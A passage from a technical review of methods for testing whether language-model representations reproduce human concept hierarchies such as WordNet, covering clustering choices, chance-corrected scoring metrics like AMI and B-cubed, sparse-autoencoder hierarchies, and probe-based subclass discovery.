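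They therefore tried cluster counts from 200 to 1,600 and chose 1,000 by inspection, as a compromise between a few huge clusters and many tiny ones. The patterns across layers were much the same with 600 clusters, which makes them more trustworthy than any particular percentage.

The number of clusters only determines where to cut the tree and doesn't change the merges. To test for hierarchy, researchers could therefore compare the whole tree with WordNet's without choosing a number. Both studies instead matched 1,000 separate clusters to separate labels, which left most of the tree's information unused.

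The linkage, or rule for merging groups, also matters. Average linkage uses the mean distance between the members of two groups, and single linkage uses the distance between their two closest members. Single linkage can produce long chains in which neighboring words are close but the two ends have little in common. *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (2026) sorted a model's token vectors into 16,000 clusters and varied the linkage, the distance measure and the number of clusters. Only single linkage changed the results much. But the paper used the clusters to estimate how uncertain a model is about its answers, and a comparison with WordNet could be more sensitive to these choices.

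Finally, the sample of words determines which categories can appear as clusters. Hawasly and colleagues clustered vectors from layer 20 of Llama-2-7B and compared the clusters with parts of speech. When they removed words that occurred fewer than 5 or more than 1,000 times, which halved the data, the share of clusters that matched a part of speech fell from 27.5 to 22.2 percent, and the share of parts of speech with at least one matching cluster fell from 55.6 to 28.9 percent. The second drop is expected because some parts of speech, such as determiners, consist almost entirely of very frequent words. The same could happen to a WordNet category whose members are mostly rare or mostly common.

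### Memory and faster algorithms

Researchers use such small samples mainly because clustering requires so much memory. The usual implementation stores the distance between every pair of vectors. For 200,000 vectors, that means about 20 billion distances, or 160 gigabytes at eight bytes each, not counting any working copies. Dalvi and colleagues put the actual requirement at about 400 gigabytes, and doubling the number of vectors would quadruple it.

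Memory becomes a limit when many occurrences of each word are clustered. With one vector for each of WordNet's 82,115 noun synsets, the pairwise distances would take only about 27 gigabytes, so a researcher could build a complete tree of WordNet's nouns on a large workstation. Finding one good vector for each synset is harder.

Hawasly and colleagues compared Ward's method with two alternatives. K-Means starts with K initial centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats until the centres stop moving. The Leaders algorithm groups nearby vectors in one pass through the data, then applies Ward's method to the group averages.

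They trained BERT on a tagging task so that they would know the correct grouping, then measured how well 600 clusters recovered the tags, using a threshold of 95 percent. The table shows the results for parts of speech in the last layer. "Tags covered" is the share of tags with at least one matching cluster. Memory and processor time are averages over the last three layers.

| Method | Tokens | Clusters matched | Tags covered | Memory | Processor time |
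|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward | 245,000 | 47.8% | 60.0% | 450 GB | 13.8 hours |
| K-Means | 245,000 | 60.2% | 60.0% | not given | not given |
| Leaders, then Ward | 906,000 | 62.0% | 71.1% | 421 GB | 14.2 hours |
| K-Means | 906,000 | 68.3% | 75.5% | 13.6 GB | 9.0 hours |

K-Means matched more clusters than Ward's method on the same data, and could handle nearly four times as much data with a fraction of the memory. The result makes sense because both methods try to reduce the squared distances within clusters, but K-Means can move a vector to a better cluster later, while Ward's method cannot undo its earlier merges.

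The comparison favours K-Means for recovering a flat set of tags from a model trained on those tags. It doesn't establish whether K-Means also recovers WordNet's categories better from an ordinary model. K-Means produces no tree, so it can't show whether the model places mammals within animals. On CCG tags, which are themselves hierarchical, Leaders matched more clusters than K-Means in two of the three layers tested.

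Two later results suggest that K-Means cannot fully replace hierarchical clustering. *Recovering the Zipfian Distribution in Unsupervised Term Discovery* (2026) found that K-Means tends to make clusters of similar size, although a few words in any language are very common and most are rare. Agglomerative clustering recovered the vocabulary of recorded speech better than K-Means in all three languages tested. WordNet's categories also differ greatly in size, so the same bias could affect attempts to recover them.

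The other result comes from *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026), which used three language models as judges to rank clusters by how well they fitted another model's predictions. The judges ranked Ward's clusters above K-Means clusters in seven of the nine settings with RoBERTa, Llama-2 and Qwen2.5-3B, sometimes by a narrow margin. The paper's own method ranked best overall. It trains a small network to assign each vector to one of a fixed set of learned codes and, like K-Means, gives a flat list of groups.

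In the same study, memory still limited hierarchical clustering. On vectors from Qwen2.5-3B, it took about 3.5 hours to cluster 100,000 tokens, needed 229 gigabytes of memory for 200,000, and failed on larger sets. K-Means clustered 500,000 tokens in about 7 minutes, and the new method took about 9.

A compromise is to form many small groups quickly and then build a tree from them. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) used K-Means to sort 3.9 million tokens into 64 clusters, then arranged these in 12 larger groups. This gives a hierarchy only above the 64 clusters. The larger groups also reflect how often text passes from one cluster to another, so they aren't a test of distance alone.

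Khatir and Reddy (2024), in *Concept Formation and Alignment in Language Models*, linked each token's vector to its nearest neighbours and looked for communities, which are sets of tokens with more links among themselves than expected by chance. They repeated this inside each community with different numbers of neighbours to build a hierarchy from the top down. They applied the method to GloVe, ALBERT and T5 and checked many of the communities against WordNet. The method doesn't require the researcher to set the number of clusters, but the researcher still has to choose the numbers of neighbours.

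### Use on newer models

Researchers still use agglomerative clustering, though mostly for purposes other than testing a taxonomy. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) used Dalvi and colleagues' procedure to explain individual predictions by showing the cluster that an important word belongs to. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) used that system, with Ward's criterion and 400 clusters, as a baseline for a newer method. *Latent Cluster Analysis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applied average linkage to GR00T N1.5, a robot-control model, and had another model name the clusters from video clips and commands.

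Sharma and colleagues extended the search for concepts to models of computer code, including DeepSeekCoder-V2-Lite, but used K-Means instead of hierarchical clustering. They removed the most frequent tokens because they tended to form large, uninformative clusters. The remaining clusters included access modifiers such as "public" and "private", and mathematical functions such as "max" and "floor". Some clusters grouped variable names that ended in the same digit, so spelling still shapes part of the representation space in newer models.

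*Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models* (2025) is a closer parallel to the WordNet question. It clustered internal representations of emotions in GPT-2 and in Llama models with up to 405 billion parameters. With only a few dozen emotions, each tree is small enough to examine as a whole. The paper compared emotion trees from three Llama models with a wheel of emotions that psychologists published in 1987. The groups in the two larger models matched the wheel better than those in the 8-billion-parameter model. But some of the paper's trees come from the models' output scores rather than their internal representations, and emotions are a much smaller and more closely related set of concepts than WordNet's nouns.

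Clustering remains weak at the level of single synsets. The *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Mosolova and colleagues that tested whether clustering can separate a word's senses in SemCor, a collection of texts hand-labelled with WordNet senses. No fully unsupervised method beat a baseline that put all occurrences of a word in one cluster.

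The baseline is strong because most words in running text appear mainly in one sense, so any unnecessary split lowers the score. *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on experiments that included average linkage, using the silhouette score to select up to 15 senses per word. A tree built from contextual vectors may thus group animals and tools fairly well, but its lowest branches may fail to separate the word senses from which WordNet is built.

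## Scoring clusters against human categories

The match rates for BERT and similar models depend on the number and size of the clusters and on how broad the human categories are. A fair score has to distinguish agreement due to the model's vectors from agreement that any grouping of the same words would produce.

### Why raw overlap misleads

The simplest score is purity, the share of words that belong to the most common human category in their cluster:

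purity = Σ over clusters (words in the cluster's most common category) / all words

Purity is the share of words that belong to the most common category in their cluster. Suppose the human categories are animals (dog and cat) and tools (hammer and saw). A clustering that reproduces them has a purity of 1, and one that pairs dog with hammer and cat with saw has a purity of 0.5. But purity is also 1 if every word has its own cluster, so researchers can't use it to weigh the quality of a clustering against the number of clusters, as the online textbook from Stanford NLP points out. The 90 percent rule in ConceptX has the same weakness because it is a purity threshold for individual clusters.

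Broad categories produce some matches by chance. If 40 percent of the words in a sample name artifacts, about 160 of every 1,000 random pairs will consist of two artifacts and count as perfect matches. Only about five in a million random clusters of 20 words would contain 18 or more artifacts. Chance is therefore a serious problem mainly for small clusters and for categories that cover nearly the whole sample.

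### Correcting for chance

Vinh, Epps and Bailey (2009), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison*, showed that the number of clusters strongly affects scores that are not corrected for chance. They assigned points to clusters at random, 10,000 times for each number of clusters, and compared the results with a fixed "true" grouping. On two common measures, the average score rose with the number of clusters, and on one of them it rose most steeply when there were few points per cluster. A random clustering with seven groups would therefore tend to score higher than a random one with three, although neither contains any information about the true grouping.

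Their correction uses mutual information, the quantity that Pimentel and colleagues estimated with probes. Here I measures how much the clustering U reveals about the human categories V. The uncertainty H(V) is the entropy −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of words in each category, so two categories of equal size have an entropy of 1 bit. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) is

AMI = (I − expected I) / (upper limit − expected I)

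The expected value is the average over all random assignments of words that keep the sizes of the clusters and categories the same. The upper limit is usually some average of the entropies of U and V. With the arithmetic average, the four words give these results:

| Clusters | Purity | I (bits) | Expected I | AMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {dog, cat}, {hammer, saw} | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| {dog, cat}, {hammer}, {saw} | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
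| {dog}, {cat}, {hammer}, {saw} | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| {dog, hammer}, {cat, saw} | 0.5 | 0 | 0.33 | −0.5 |

AMI is 0 for single-word clusters whatever the number of words N. The cluster identifies the word and the word determines the category, so the mutual information I equals H(V). Shuffling the words still leaves one word in each cluster, so every random version has the same mutual information. The expected value is therefore also H(V), and the numerator is 0. The upper limit is the average of log₂ N and H(V), which is larger than H(V) as long as some category has more than one word, so the denominator is positive and AMI is 0.

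The adjusted Rand index (ARI) applies the same kind of correction to the number of word pairs on which the clustering and the human categories agree, either by keeping the two words together or by separating them. Both scores are popular, but Romano, Vinh and colleagues (2015), in *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures*, found little guidance on when to prefer each.

AMI corrects for chance agreement, but it can still be high when clusters reflect something other than meaning. If most animal names in a sample are short and most tool names are long, clustering by length will give a high AMI. The score also falls when clusters are finer than the human categories. In the second row of the table, no cluster mixes animals with tools, yet AMI is only 0.57 because the tools are split. A model that separates birds, fish and mammals would also score lower against the single label "animal",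 even though WordNet separates them at a lower level.

### Scoring the whole tree

AMI scores only one cut of the tree. To score the whole tree, the researcher computes the correlation, across all pairs of words, between the height at which two words first join in the tree and the number of links between them in WordNet. The height is the distance, or other linkage value, at which the algorithm merges the two words' groups.

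In the earlier example of Ward's method, dog and cat joined at a height of 0.5, hammer and saw at 2, and the animals and tools at 42.25. If WordNet has four links between dog and cat, two between hammer and saw, and twelve between any animal and any tool, the correlation between joining heights and link counts over the six pairs is 0.99. In the version where capitalisation dominated the distances, dog joined hammer at 18, cat joined saw at 24.5, and the two groups joined at 102.25, which gives a correlation of −0.49.

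This is a variant of the cophenetic correlation, which normally compares the merge heights with the original distances between the vectors. The usual version measures how well the tree represents the vectors, so it can be high even if the tree is unrelated to WordNet.

The WordNet version has its own weaknesses. Most pairs of words in a large tree join only near the top, so a correct division into a few broad groups can produce a good score even if the lower branches are wrong. WordNet's uneven depth also distorts the path lengths. Each word appears in many pairs, so the pairs aren't independent, and the usual significance test for a correlation would greatly overstate the evidence. A better test is to shuffle the words among the leaves many times and count how often a shuffled tree scores at least as well as the original.

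### Modern models and classic psychology experiments

The largest comparison of this kind uses a flat clustering and categories from psychology instead of WordNet. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) digitised data on 1,049 items in 34 categories from three 1970s studies, in which people rated how well items such as "chair" fit categories such as "furniture". They tested more than 40 models, including BERT and models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with up to 72 billion parameters.

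For each model, the researchers took static vectors from the input layer and contextual vectors from every later layer, using the sentence "This is a" followed by the item. When the tokenizer split an item, they averaged the vectors of its pieces. They then ran K-Means with as many clusters as there were human categories, but gave it no information about which items belonged to each category.

The average AMI was about 0.45 for the static vectors and 0.55 for each model's best layer. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times larger. Word2vec and GloVe rivalled the modern models' best scores, although the comparison favoured the modern models. Shani and colleagues chose each model's best layer by its agreement with the human categories, while word2vec and GloVe each had only one set of vectors.

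Word2vec can't write a sentence, answer a question or tell which sense of "board" a speaker means, yet its AMI is on a par with that of language models that can do all three. This is a strong reason not to treat AMI as a measure of understanding. AMI measures how strongly broad categories shape the distances between vectors, and simple statistics about which words occur together are enough to produce that effect. A modern model may also store much of its information about chairs in directions that contribute little to those distances, or compute it only when a question requires it.

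The exact scores are uncertain because the paper's appendix gives much lower values for the static vectors. In the appendix table, BERT-large scores between 0.16 and 0.27 on the three datasets, and Llama 3.1 70B scores below 0.04. The table also lists negative values for normalized mutual information, which can't be negative, so at least some of its labels or values are wrong. BERT's lead over the Llama models appears in both sets of results, so it is more trustworthy than any single score.

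Model size made no consistent difference in English. When Shani and colleagues translated the items into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian, they found that larger models scored higher, which they attribute to the smaller amount of training text in those languages. *Large language models partially converge toward human-like concept organization* (2023) reported that, across four model families, bigger and better models organise concepts more like human knowledge bases. The two studies used different human standards, so they don't directly contradict each other, but the trend with size evidently doesn't hold for every standard.

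In training snapshots of OLMo-7B, an open model, the categories formed early. AMI rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 training steps, and only slowly afterwards. He and colleagues similarly found that probes could decode most supersenses from Pythia early in training.

Shani and colleagues also argue that models compress concepts more efficiently than people do. Their measure adds the information needed to identify an item's cluster to the average squared distance between items and the centre of their cluster. The models' clusters scored better than the human categories. But K-Means, which produced the models' clusters, is designed to reduce those squared distances, and the people in the experiments did not use the models' vectors. Much of the difference therefore comes from the method and is weak evidence about how people think.

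### Typical and untypical members

AMI and WordNet both give every member of a category equal weight, although people consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin. Shani and colleagues therefore tested typicality separately. They measured the cosine similarity between the vectors for each item and its category name, then computed the rank correlation between these similarities and human ratings of how typical each item is.

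For most models, the correlation was below 0.2. With static vectors, it ranged from 0.25 to 0.38 for BERT-large, from 0.32 to 0.35 for GloVe and from 0.35 to 0.44 for word2vec, depending on the dataset. BERT-large's correlations were lower in the layer with its best AMI, between −0.12 and 0.15. So a layer that separates birds from furniture well may capture differences among birds poorly.

These weak correlations may partly reflect the choice of reference point. Lovón-Melgarejo and colleagues found that BERT usually puts a concept closer to its sibling than to its parent, so the vector for the word "bird" may be some distance from the vectors for particular birds. The centre of those vectors could be a better reference. The paper that reports the correlations describes a comparison with the category name in its main text, but with the centre of the cluster in the captions of its result tables,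 so it is unclear which comparison produced the numbers. Both comparisons measure only distances, and a trained probe might still recover typicality from the same vectors.

### Class trees and the SUMO ontology

Schwalbe, Keser and colleagues (2026) scored whole trees in *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings*. Vision-language models such as CLIP place images and text in the same space, so a photograph of a dog lies near the words "a photo of a dog". The study covered 13 of these models and four image collections: CIFAR-10 (10 classes), CIFAR-100 (100 classes), ImageNet (1,000 classes) and a collection of 200 kinds of birds.

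For each class, Schwalbe and colleagues averaged the vectors of its training images, of its text descriptions, or of both. They clustered the classes into a tree using average linkage and named each branching point after the closest entry in a list of WordNet concepts, using each name only once. They then compared the trees with SUMO, OpenCyc and Yago, three general ontologies linked to WordNet.

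Their main score checks each link in the tree. For the parent and the child, it finds the lowest SUMO concept that covers all the classes below them, and counts the steps δ from the parent's concept down to the child's:

link score = min(1, 2/δ), or 0 if there is no path

The tree's consistency is the average over all links. With SUMO as the standard, it ranged from 0.86 to 0.89 across the 13 models.

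The formula makes high scores like these easy to get. The classes below a child are always a subset of those below its parent, so the parent's SUMO concept also covers the child's classes. If SUMO were a strict tree, there would always be a path between the two concepts, and no link could score 0. Even a tree that mixes unrelated classes could score well, because many parents and children would share the same very general concept, with no distance between them to lower the score. A score of 0.86 is therefore hard to interpret without the scores of random trees for comparison.

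In the bird collection, the models identified the right bird in only 4.4 percent of images when text descriptions represented the classes, yet the trees had a SUMO consistency of 0.98. The consistency is probably high because SUMO has few distinctions among kinds of birds for a tree to violate.

This also weakens the paper's conclusion that accuracy trades off against agreement with human ontologies. Across 156 combinations of model, collection and type of class vector, the correlation between accuracy and SUMO consistency was −0.46, but differences between the collections could produce much of it. CIFAR-10 had the highest accuracy and the lowest SUMO consistency, at about 0.80 to 0.82, while the birds described in text had very low accuracy and almost perfect consistency. When the results are averaged for each model, the most accurate one, a version of SigLIP, also has the highest SUMO consistency.

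Trees from text matched the ontologies slightly better than trees from images, by 0.015 on average, a small difference given the standard deviation of 0.032 between experiments. The text and image trees of the same model were 0.56 to 0.65 apart on average in normalized tree edit distance, where 0 means identical. Two random binary trees with 1,000 leaves are about 0.54 apart, so by this measure a model's text and image trees are no more alike than random trees. However, the measure may miss similarities in the broad groups.

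Schwalbe and colleagues also tested whether the trees describe how the models classify images. They classified each image by starting at the top of the tree and repeatedly choosing the closer branch. On CIFAR-10, this was 82 percent accurate, compared with 87 percent when they chose the closest class directly. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 67.5 percent with the direct method to 18 percent with the tree. So a large tree can look plausible to a person and still be a poor summary of the distances used to build it.

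### Hierarchies in sparse autoencoders

Clustering puts each item in only one group at each level, but a dog is both a canine and a domestic animal. Sparse autoencoders allow this overlap. They are networks that learn to rebuild a model's vector from a few active features out of several thousand. One feature might respond to birds in general and another to chickens, and both can be active for the same picture.

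In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) tested six types of sparse autoencoder on image vectors from CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma-4 E2B. Each autoencoder had about 6,100 features, of which at most 64 counted as active at a time. For five of the types, they built a hierarchy from 500,000 CLIP vectors. One feature became the parent of another if it was active in at least 90 percent of the cases where the other was, with stronger activations counting for more. The sixth type has a hierarchy built into its design. They scored the results on another 500,000 vectors.

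The study used seven measures that need no human labels. One checks whether a child is more specific than its parent, meaning that it is activated by images that are more alike. Others check whether siblings are similar and whether parents and children become active together. These measures test whether the features have the general properties of a human taxonomy, without matching them to WordNet concepts. To validate the specificity measure, the study applied it to ImageNet's class hierarchy, which comes from WordNet. The child scored as more specific than its parent in 94 percent of pairs.

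Most of the learned hierarchies had little below their second level. The exception was a type that learns to rebuild the vector with several different numbers of active features at once. On CLIP, its hierarchy had 3,341 features, 1,147 of them at the third level or deeper. The clearest step from general to specific was between the first two levels. The type with a built-in hierarchy did poorly. Its parent features were usually more specific than their children, and many of the children responded to images with no evident common theme. Another type produced no hierarchy on CLIP.

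The main obstacle was absorption. A feature for chickens can partly replace the feature for birds, so that the bird feature stays off when a chicken appears. Training rewards this because fewer features are active, but the features then no longer reflect the fact that every chicken is a bird. Grandien and colleagues also found a milder form, in which both features are active but the parent weakens as the child strengthens. All the types that produced a hierarchy had many groups with this pattern.

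They also adapted the cophenetic correlation by replacing the merge height with the depth of two features' lowest shared ancestor. On CLIP, the correlations ranged from 0.02 to 0.25, so similar features were only slightly more likely to be close together in the hierarchy. Since the autoencoders used only image data, the results may not apply to a language model's word vectors.

### Reading a mismatch

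A low score can come from the model's vectors, from the clustering, or from a reasonable grouping that differs from the human one. A probe on the same vectors helps distinguish the first two causes. If the probe correctly identifies animals among new words but no animal cluster forms, researchers can rescale the vectors, change the linkage or vary the number of clusters to see whether the group appears. They can also check whether the tree has distorted the distances by using the ordinary cophenetic correlation. If neither a probe nor any reasonable clustering recovers the category, the model probably represents it weakly, at least in that layer.

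The choice of human ontology can affect the score more than the choice of model. The trees that scored 0.86 to 0.89 against SUMO scored only 0.77 to 0.79 against Yago. That gap of about 0.1 is roughly four times the difference between the best and worst models on SUMO.

Whether an unexpected grouping is a valid alternative depends on what its members share. *Unveiling Ontological Commitment in Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a frog, a cat, a dog and a horse. A model could separate the frog from the three mammals, or divide the four by the typical background of their photographs. Backgrounds may help sort pictures, but they are a poor basis for conclusions about animals. In the study by Grandien and colleagues, one of the autoencoders grouped swimming pools with billiard tables under a single feature, apparently because CLIP learned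 from captions that use "pool" for both. The two have little in common except the word, so WordNet correctly separates them.

BERT's division of animals into land, sea and air groups is easier to defend as a meaningful grouping. It cuts across WordNet's taxonomy, but someone who knows that an unfamiliar animal belongs to the sea group can predict where it lives and probably how it moves. Researchers could test other unexpected clusters by interpreting each one from some of its words, then checking whether membership predicts facts about the rest.

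## Methods that combine binary probes with clustering

A probe finds only the categories that a researcher supplies, while clustering groups vectors by whichever differences most affect the distances between them. Researchers have combined the two methods in two ways to get around these limits. In latent subclass learning, a probe trained on one yes-or-no question also sorts the "yes" items into groups that the researcher did not label. The other design trains a separate binary probe for each of several concepts and then clusters the probe directions. The main studies tested kinds of names and kinds of moral concern instead of WordNet's nouns, but either design would work for nouns too.

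### Letting a probe invent subclasses

An ordinary binary probe has one weight vector. The probe that Michael and colleagues proposed has N of them, W_1 to W_N. Each gives the item a latent score, W_i · x, and the probe combines the scores into one probability:

P(y = 1 | x) = sigmoid(log Σ exp(W_i · x))

If S is the sum of the exponentials of the latent scores, the probability of a "yes" is S / (1 + S), so one high score is enough for a "yes". Suppose an item's latent scores for three subclasses are 2, −1 and −1. The exponentials are 7.39, 0.37 and 0.37, and their sum is about 8.12, so the probability is 8.12/9.12, or 0.89. The item goes to the first subclass, which has the highest score and contributes 91 percent of the sum.

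With scores of −1, 2 and −1, the probability would still be 0.89, but the item would go to the second subclass. The training label therefore gives the probe no information about which subclass is right. Groups can still form because training moves each W_i in proportion to (y − p)q_i x, where p is the predicted probability and q_i is the subclass's share of the sum. When the first score is 2 and the others are −1, the first weight vector gets 91 percent of the correction. It moves toward the item, much as a K-Means centre moves toward its members, and will then score similar items higher.

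*Subclass Distillation* (2020) used a similar classifier to train another network. The "teacher" network learned to divide the classes into subclasses of its own, which gave a "student" network, trained to imitate it, more information about each example than a yes-or-no label would.

Nothing so far stops the probe from putting every item in the same subclass. Michael and colleagues therefore added two terms to the loss, where H is entropy:

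spread term = log N − H(average subclass shares over a batch of items)

certainty term = average over the items of H(the item's own subclass shares)

The spread term is zero when the batch uses all the subclasses equally, and the certainty term is zero when every item belongs entirely to one subclass. The example item has an entropy of 0.37, out of a maximum of log 3, or 1.10. If both terms have the same weight, minimising their sum maximises the mutual information between an item and its subclass. Both weights were 1.5 in the main experiments.

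### Scoring categories that nobody supplied

One of their tasks was to recognise named entities, such as people, dates and organisations. The probe had to distinguish phrases that name an entity from other noun phrases, and it had 32 subclasses available. The human labels for the kinds of entity were not used to train the probe, but were used afterwards to score its groups.

The main score was B-cubed, which rates each item separately. An item's precision is the share of its cluster that has the same human label, and its recall is the share of all items with that label that are in its cluster. For the clusters {dog, cat, hammer} and {saw}, precision is 2/3 for dog and cat, 1/3 for hammer and 1 for saw, an average of 0.67. Recall is 1 for the animals and 1/2 for the tools, an average of 0.75. The F1 score is therefore 0.71. Putting all four words in a single cluster would still score 0.67,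 so B-cubed scores, unlike AMI scores, need to be reported with a baseline.

They also reported an effective number of classes, which is the exponential of the entropy of the cluster sizes. It is 2 for two equal clusters and 1.4 for two clusters that hold 90 and 10 percent of the data. The table shows the results for BERT-large.

| Training | B-cubed F1 | Effective classes | Yes-or-no accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
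| Full human labels | 0.87 | 8.6 | 0.94 |
| Yes-or-no labels, both terms | 0.48 | 7.0 | 0.88 |
| Yes-or-no labels, neither term | 0.41 | 2.9 | 0.96 |
| Yes-or-no labels, spread term only | 0.27 | 4.8 | 0.96 |
| Yes-or-no labels, certainty term only | 0.23 | 1.0 | 0.93 |
| Everything in one cluster | 0.23 | 1.0 | – |

The human labels have an effective number of 9.7. With the spread term alone, the probe achieved variety by dividing almost every item evenly among all 32 subclasses, while with the certainty term alone it put every item in one subclass. Using both terms gave clear and varied groups but lowered accuracy on the original question from 0.96 to 0.88.

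The score of 0.48 is slightly inflated because Michael and colleagues chose the weights of the two terms by comparing the resulting groups with the human labels. They used the same weights for every model and task. In that main run, BERT-large and ELMo both scored 0.50. A baseline that gave the probe only BERT's context-free vectors scored 0.26, barely above the single-cluster score.

To see which labels ended up together, they used normalised pointwise mutual information (nPMI):

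nPMI(a, b) = log[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] / −log P(a, b)

P(a, b) measures how often labels a and b occur together within a cluster. If persons and places each make up 20 percent of the entities, chance alone would give a joint frequency of 4 percent. An actual frequency of 8 percent gives an nPMI of 0.27, and 1 percent gives −0.30. nPMI ranges from −1, when the labels never share a cluster, to 1, when they occur only together.

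F1 and nPMI can disagree. On another task, labelling the role a phrase plays in relation to a verb, the context-free baseline had a higher F1 score than BERT-large (0.26 against 0.24). But the baseline used far fewer classes, which raises recall, and its nPMI values were close to zero, so its groups were almost unrelated to the human-defined roles.

### Persons in ELMo and dates in BERT

ELMo's groups contained a clear category of persons, with an F1 score of 0.81. BERT scored 0.48 for persons because it grouped people with places and nationalities. BERT did better on dates, scoring 0.70 to ELMo's 0.38. Michael and colleagues suggest that BERT may be worse at persons because its tokenizer splits rare words, including many names, into pieces.

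Some of the groups differ sensibly from the human labels. The human labels separate cardinal numbers ("three") from ordinal ones ("third"), but both models grouped ordinals with small cardinals, up to about seven, and kept larger numbers separate. An ordinary probe trained on the human labels could not have revealed this division.

Events, laws and languages scored 0.03 or less in both models. Michael and colleagues think recognising these takes more specialised knowledge of the world. The method may also lower these scores, because its spread term favours groups of similar size and so discourages a separate subclass for a rare kind of entity.

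Training starts from random weights, so each run can produce different groups. The paper therefore trains five probes, compares their groupings pairwise with B-cubed, and reports the probe that agrees best with the other four. This selects a typical run instead of the one closest to the human labels. The paper describes the variation between runs as low and the main patterns as present in all five, but gives no figure for the average agreement.

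### Why a rediscovered category is stronger evidence

A probe trained on the label "person" can succeed by using a faint pattern that has little effect on the rest of the representation space. Latent subclass learning does not reward the probe for separating persons from dates, since the right answer for both is "yes". Any clear and even division would score equally well on the two entropy terms.

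Very few such divisions would resemble a human category by chance. If 20 of 100 entities are persons, fewer than one in a billion of the possible groups of 20 contain at least 15 persons. When the method finds such a group without labels, the difference between persons and other entities is probably among the clearest in the probe's input vectors. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) lists the method among ordinary binary probes. However, its match with a human category is stronger evidence of a clear difference in the vectors than a match from a probe trained on labels for that category.

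A match does not show what information the vectors encode. Dates often contain digits or the names of months, so they could form a group because of their spelling. The context-free baseline makes this less likely, because it used the same word pieces and recovered almost none of the human categories.

The number of groups is much weaker evidence than their content. In a task on whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the human scheme has only one positive class, yet the probe on BERT-large used an effective 15.6 groups. Michael and colleagues take this as a sign of finer structure in the vectors. But the spread term rewards extra groups, so they would have to examine the groups' members to know whether the groups mean anything. The context-free baseline used only 1.6, so the term doesn't produce many groups from every kind of vector.

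If latent subclass learning doesn't find a category, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it. Training with full labels raised BERT-large's F1 score from 0.48 to 0.87, so latent subclass learning missed much of the information about kinds of entity in the model's vectors. Michael and colleagues describe their test as highly specific but low in power.

### Clustering the directions of separate probes

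The other design starts with concepts that people have already named and examines how a model arranges them. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) applies it to Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The theory groups the first three, which protect individuals, separately from the last three, which bind people into communities. If a model arranges these concerns as the theory does, its directions for the six concerns should form the same two groups.

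The main tests used OLMo-2 1B, an open model with 16 layers and vectors of 2,048 numbers. For each foundation there were 40 pairs of sentences, written by another language model. One sentence in each pair had moral content of the relevant kind, and the other was a neutral sentence of similar length, structure and topic. The procedure for each layer was:

1. Average the model's vectors over the tokens of each sentence.
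2. Train a linear probe for each foundation on 32 pairs, keeping 8 pairs for testing.
3. Scale each probe direction to length 1.
4. Compute the cosine between every two directions, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular.
5. Cluster the directions by Ward's method, using 1 − cosine as the distance.

All six probes reached 100 percent accuracy in at least one layer, although each had only 16 test sentences. The average cosine between the probes' directions was about 0.26 in the middle and later layers, an angle of roughly 75 degrees, compared with 0.06 in the untrained model. The six directions are therefore clearly distinct but partly aligned.

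The size of the cosine depends heavily on what the probes contrast the concepts with, as a set of controls shows:

| Directions | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| Random vectors | about 0 |
| Six non-moral concepts, each with its own matched sentences | 0.013 |
| Six moral foundations, each with its own matched sentences | 0.26 |
| Six non-moral concepts, all with the same neutral sentences | 0.53 |

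If every probe has the same negative examples, every direction points away from them, which is enough to make the directions similar. Contrasting the six concepts with one another would instead push the directions apart. If the directions were computed as differences between averages, with groups of equal size and directions of equal length, their average cosine would be −1/5. Matched pairs avoid both distortions, so the comparison of 0.26 with 0.013 is the fairest in the table.

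This doesn't show that the common part is specifically moral. The non-moral concepts were sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic, which are largely unrelated. Six related non-moral concepts, such as emotions or kinds of vehicle, might also have a high average cosine. Reblitz-Richardson also suggests that the common part might reflect emotional charge, but didn't run the control that would settle this.

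### A test that could not succeed

No layer produced the theory's two groups. In layer 7, loyalty joined authority first, then liberty joined them, care joined fairness, and sanctity joined the group containing authority. The tree is weak evidence of any structure. For vectors of length 1, merging two single items under Ward's method increases the within-cluster sum of squares by exactly 1 − cosine. The cosines reported for layer 7 give increases of 0.67, 0.68, 0.74, 0.77 and 0.83 for the five merges. If all pairs of directions had the same cosine of 0.26, there would be no groups, and every merge would increase the sum by 0.74. The actual increases stay close to 0.74 and have no jump that would mark a natural division.

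Reblitz-Richardson used a permutation test to evaluate the two-group split. The test statistic was the average cosine within the two groups minus the average cosine between them, which in layer 7 was 0.265 − 0.260 = 0.005. The test computed the same difference for every other way of dividing the six foundations into two groups of three. The p-value was the share of divisions whose difference was at least as large as that of the theory's division.

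There are 20 ways to choose three of the six foundations, but only ten distinct splits, because choosing care, fairness and liberty gives the same split as choosing the other three. Even if the theory's split were the best, its p-value would be 0.10, so the test could not reach the usual threshold of 0.05. With eight concepts in two groups of four, there would be 35 splits and a minimum p-value of about 0.03.

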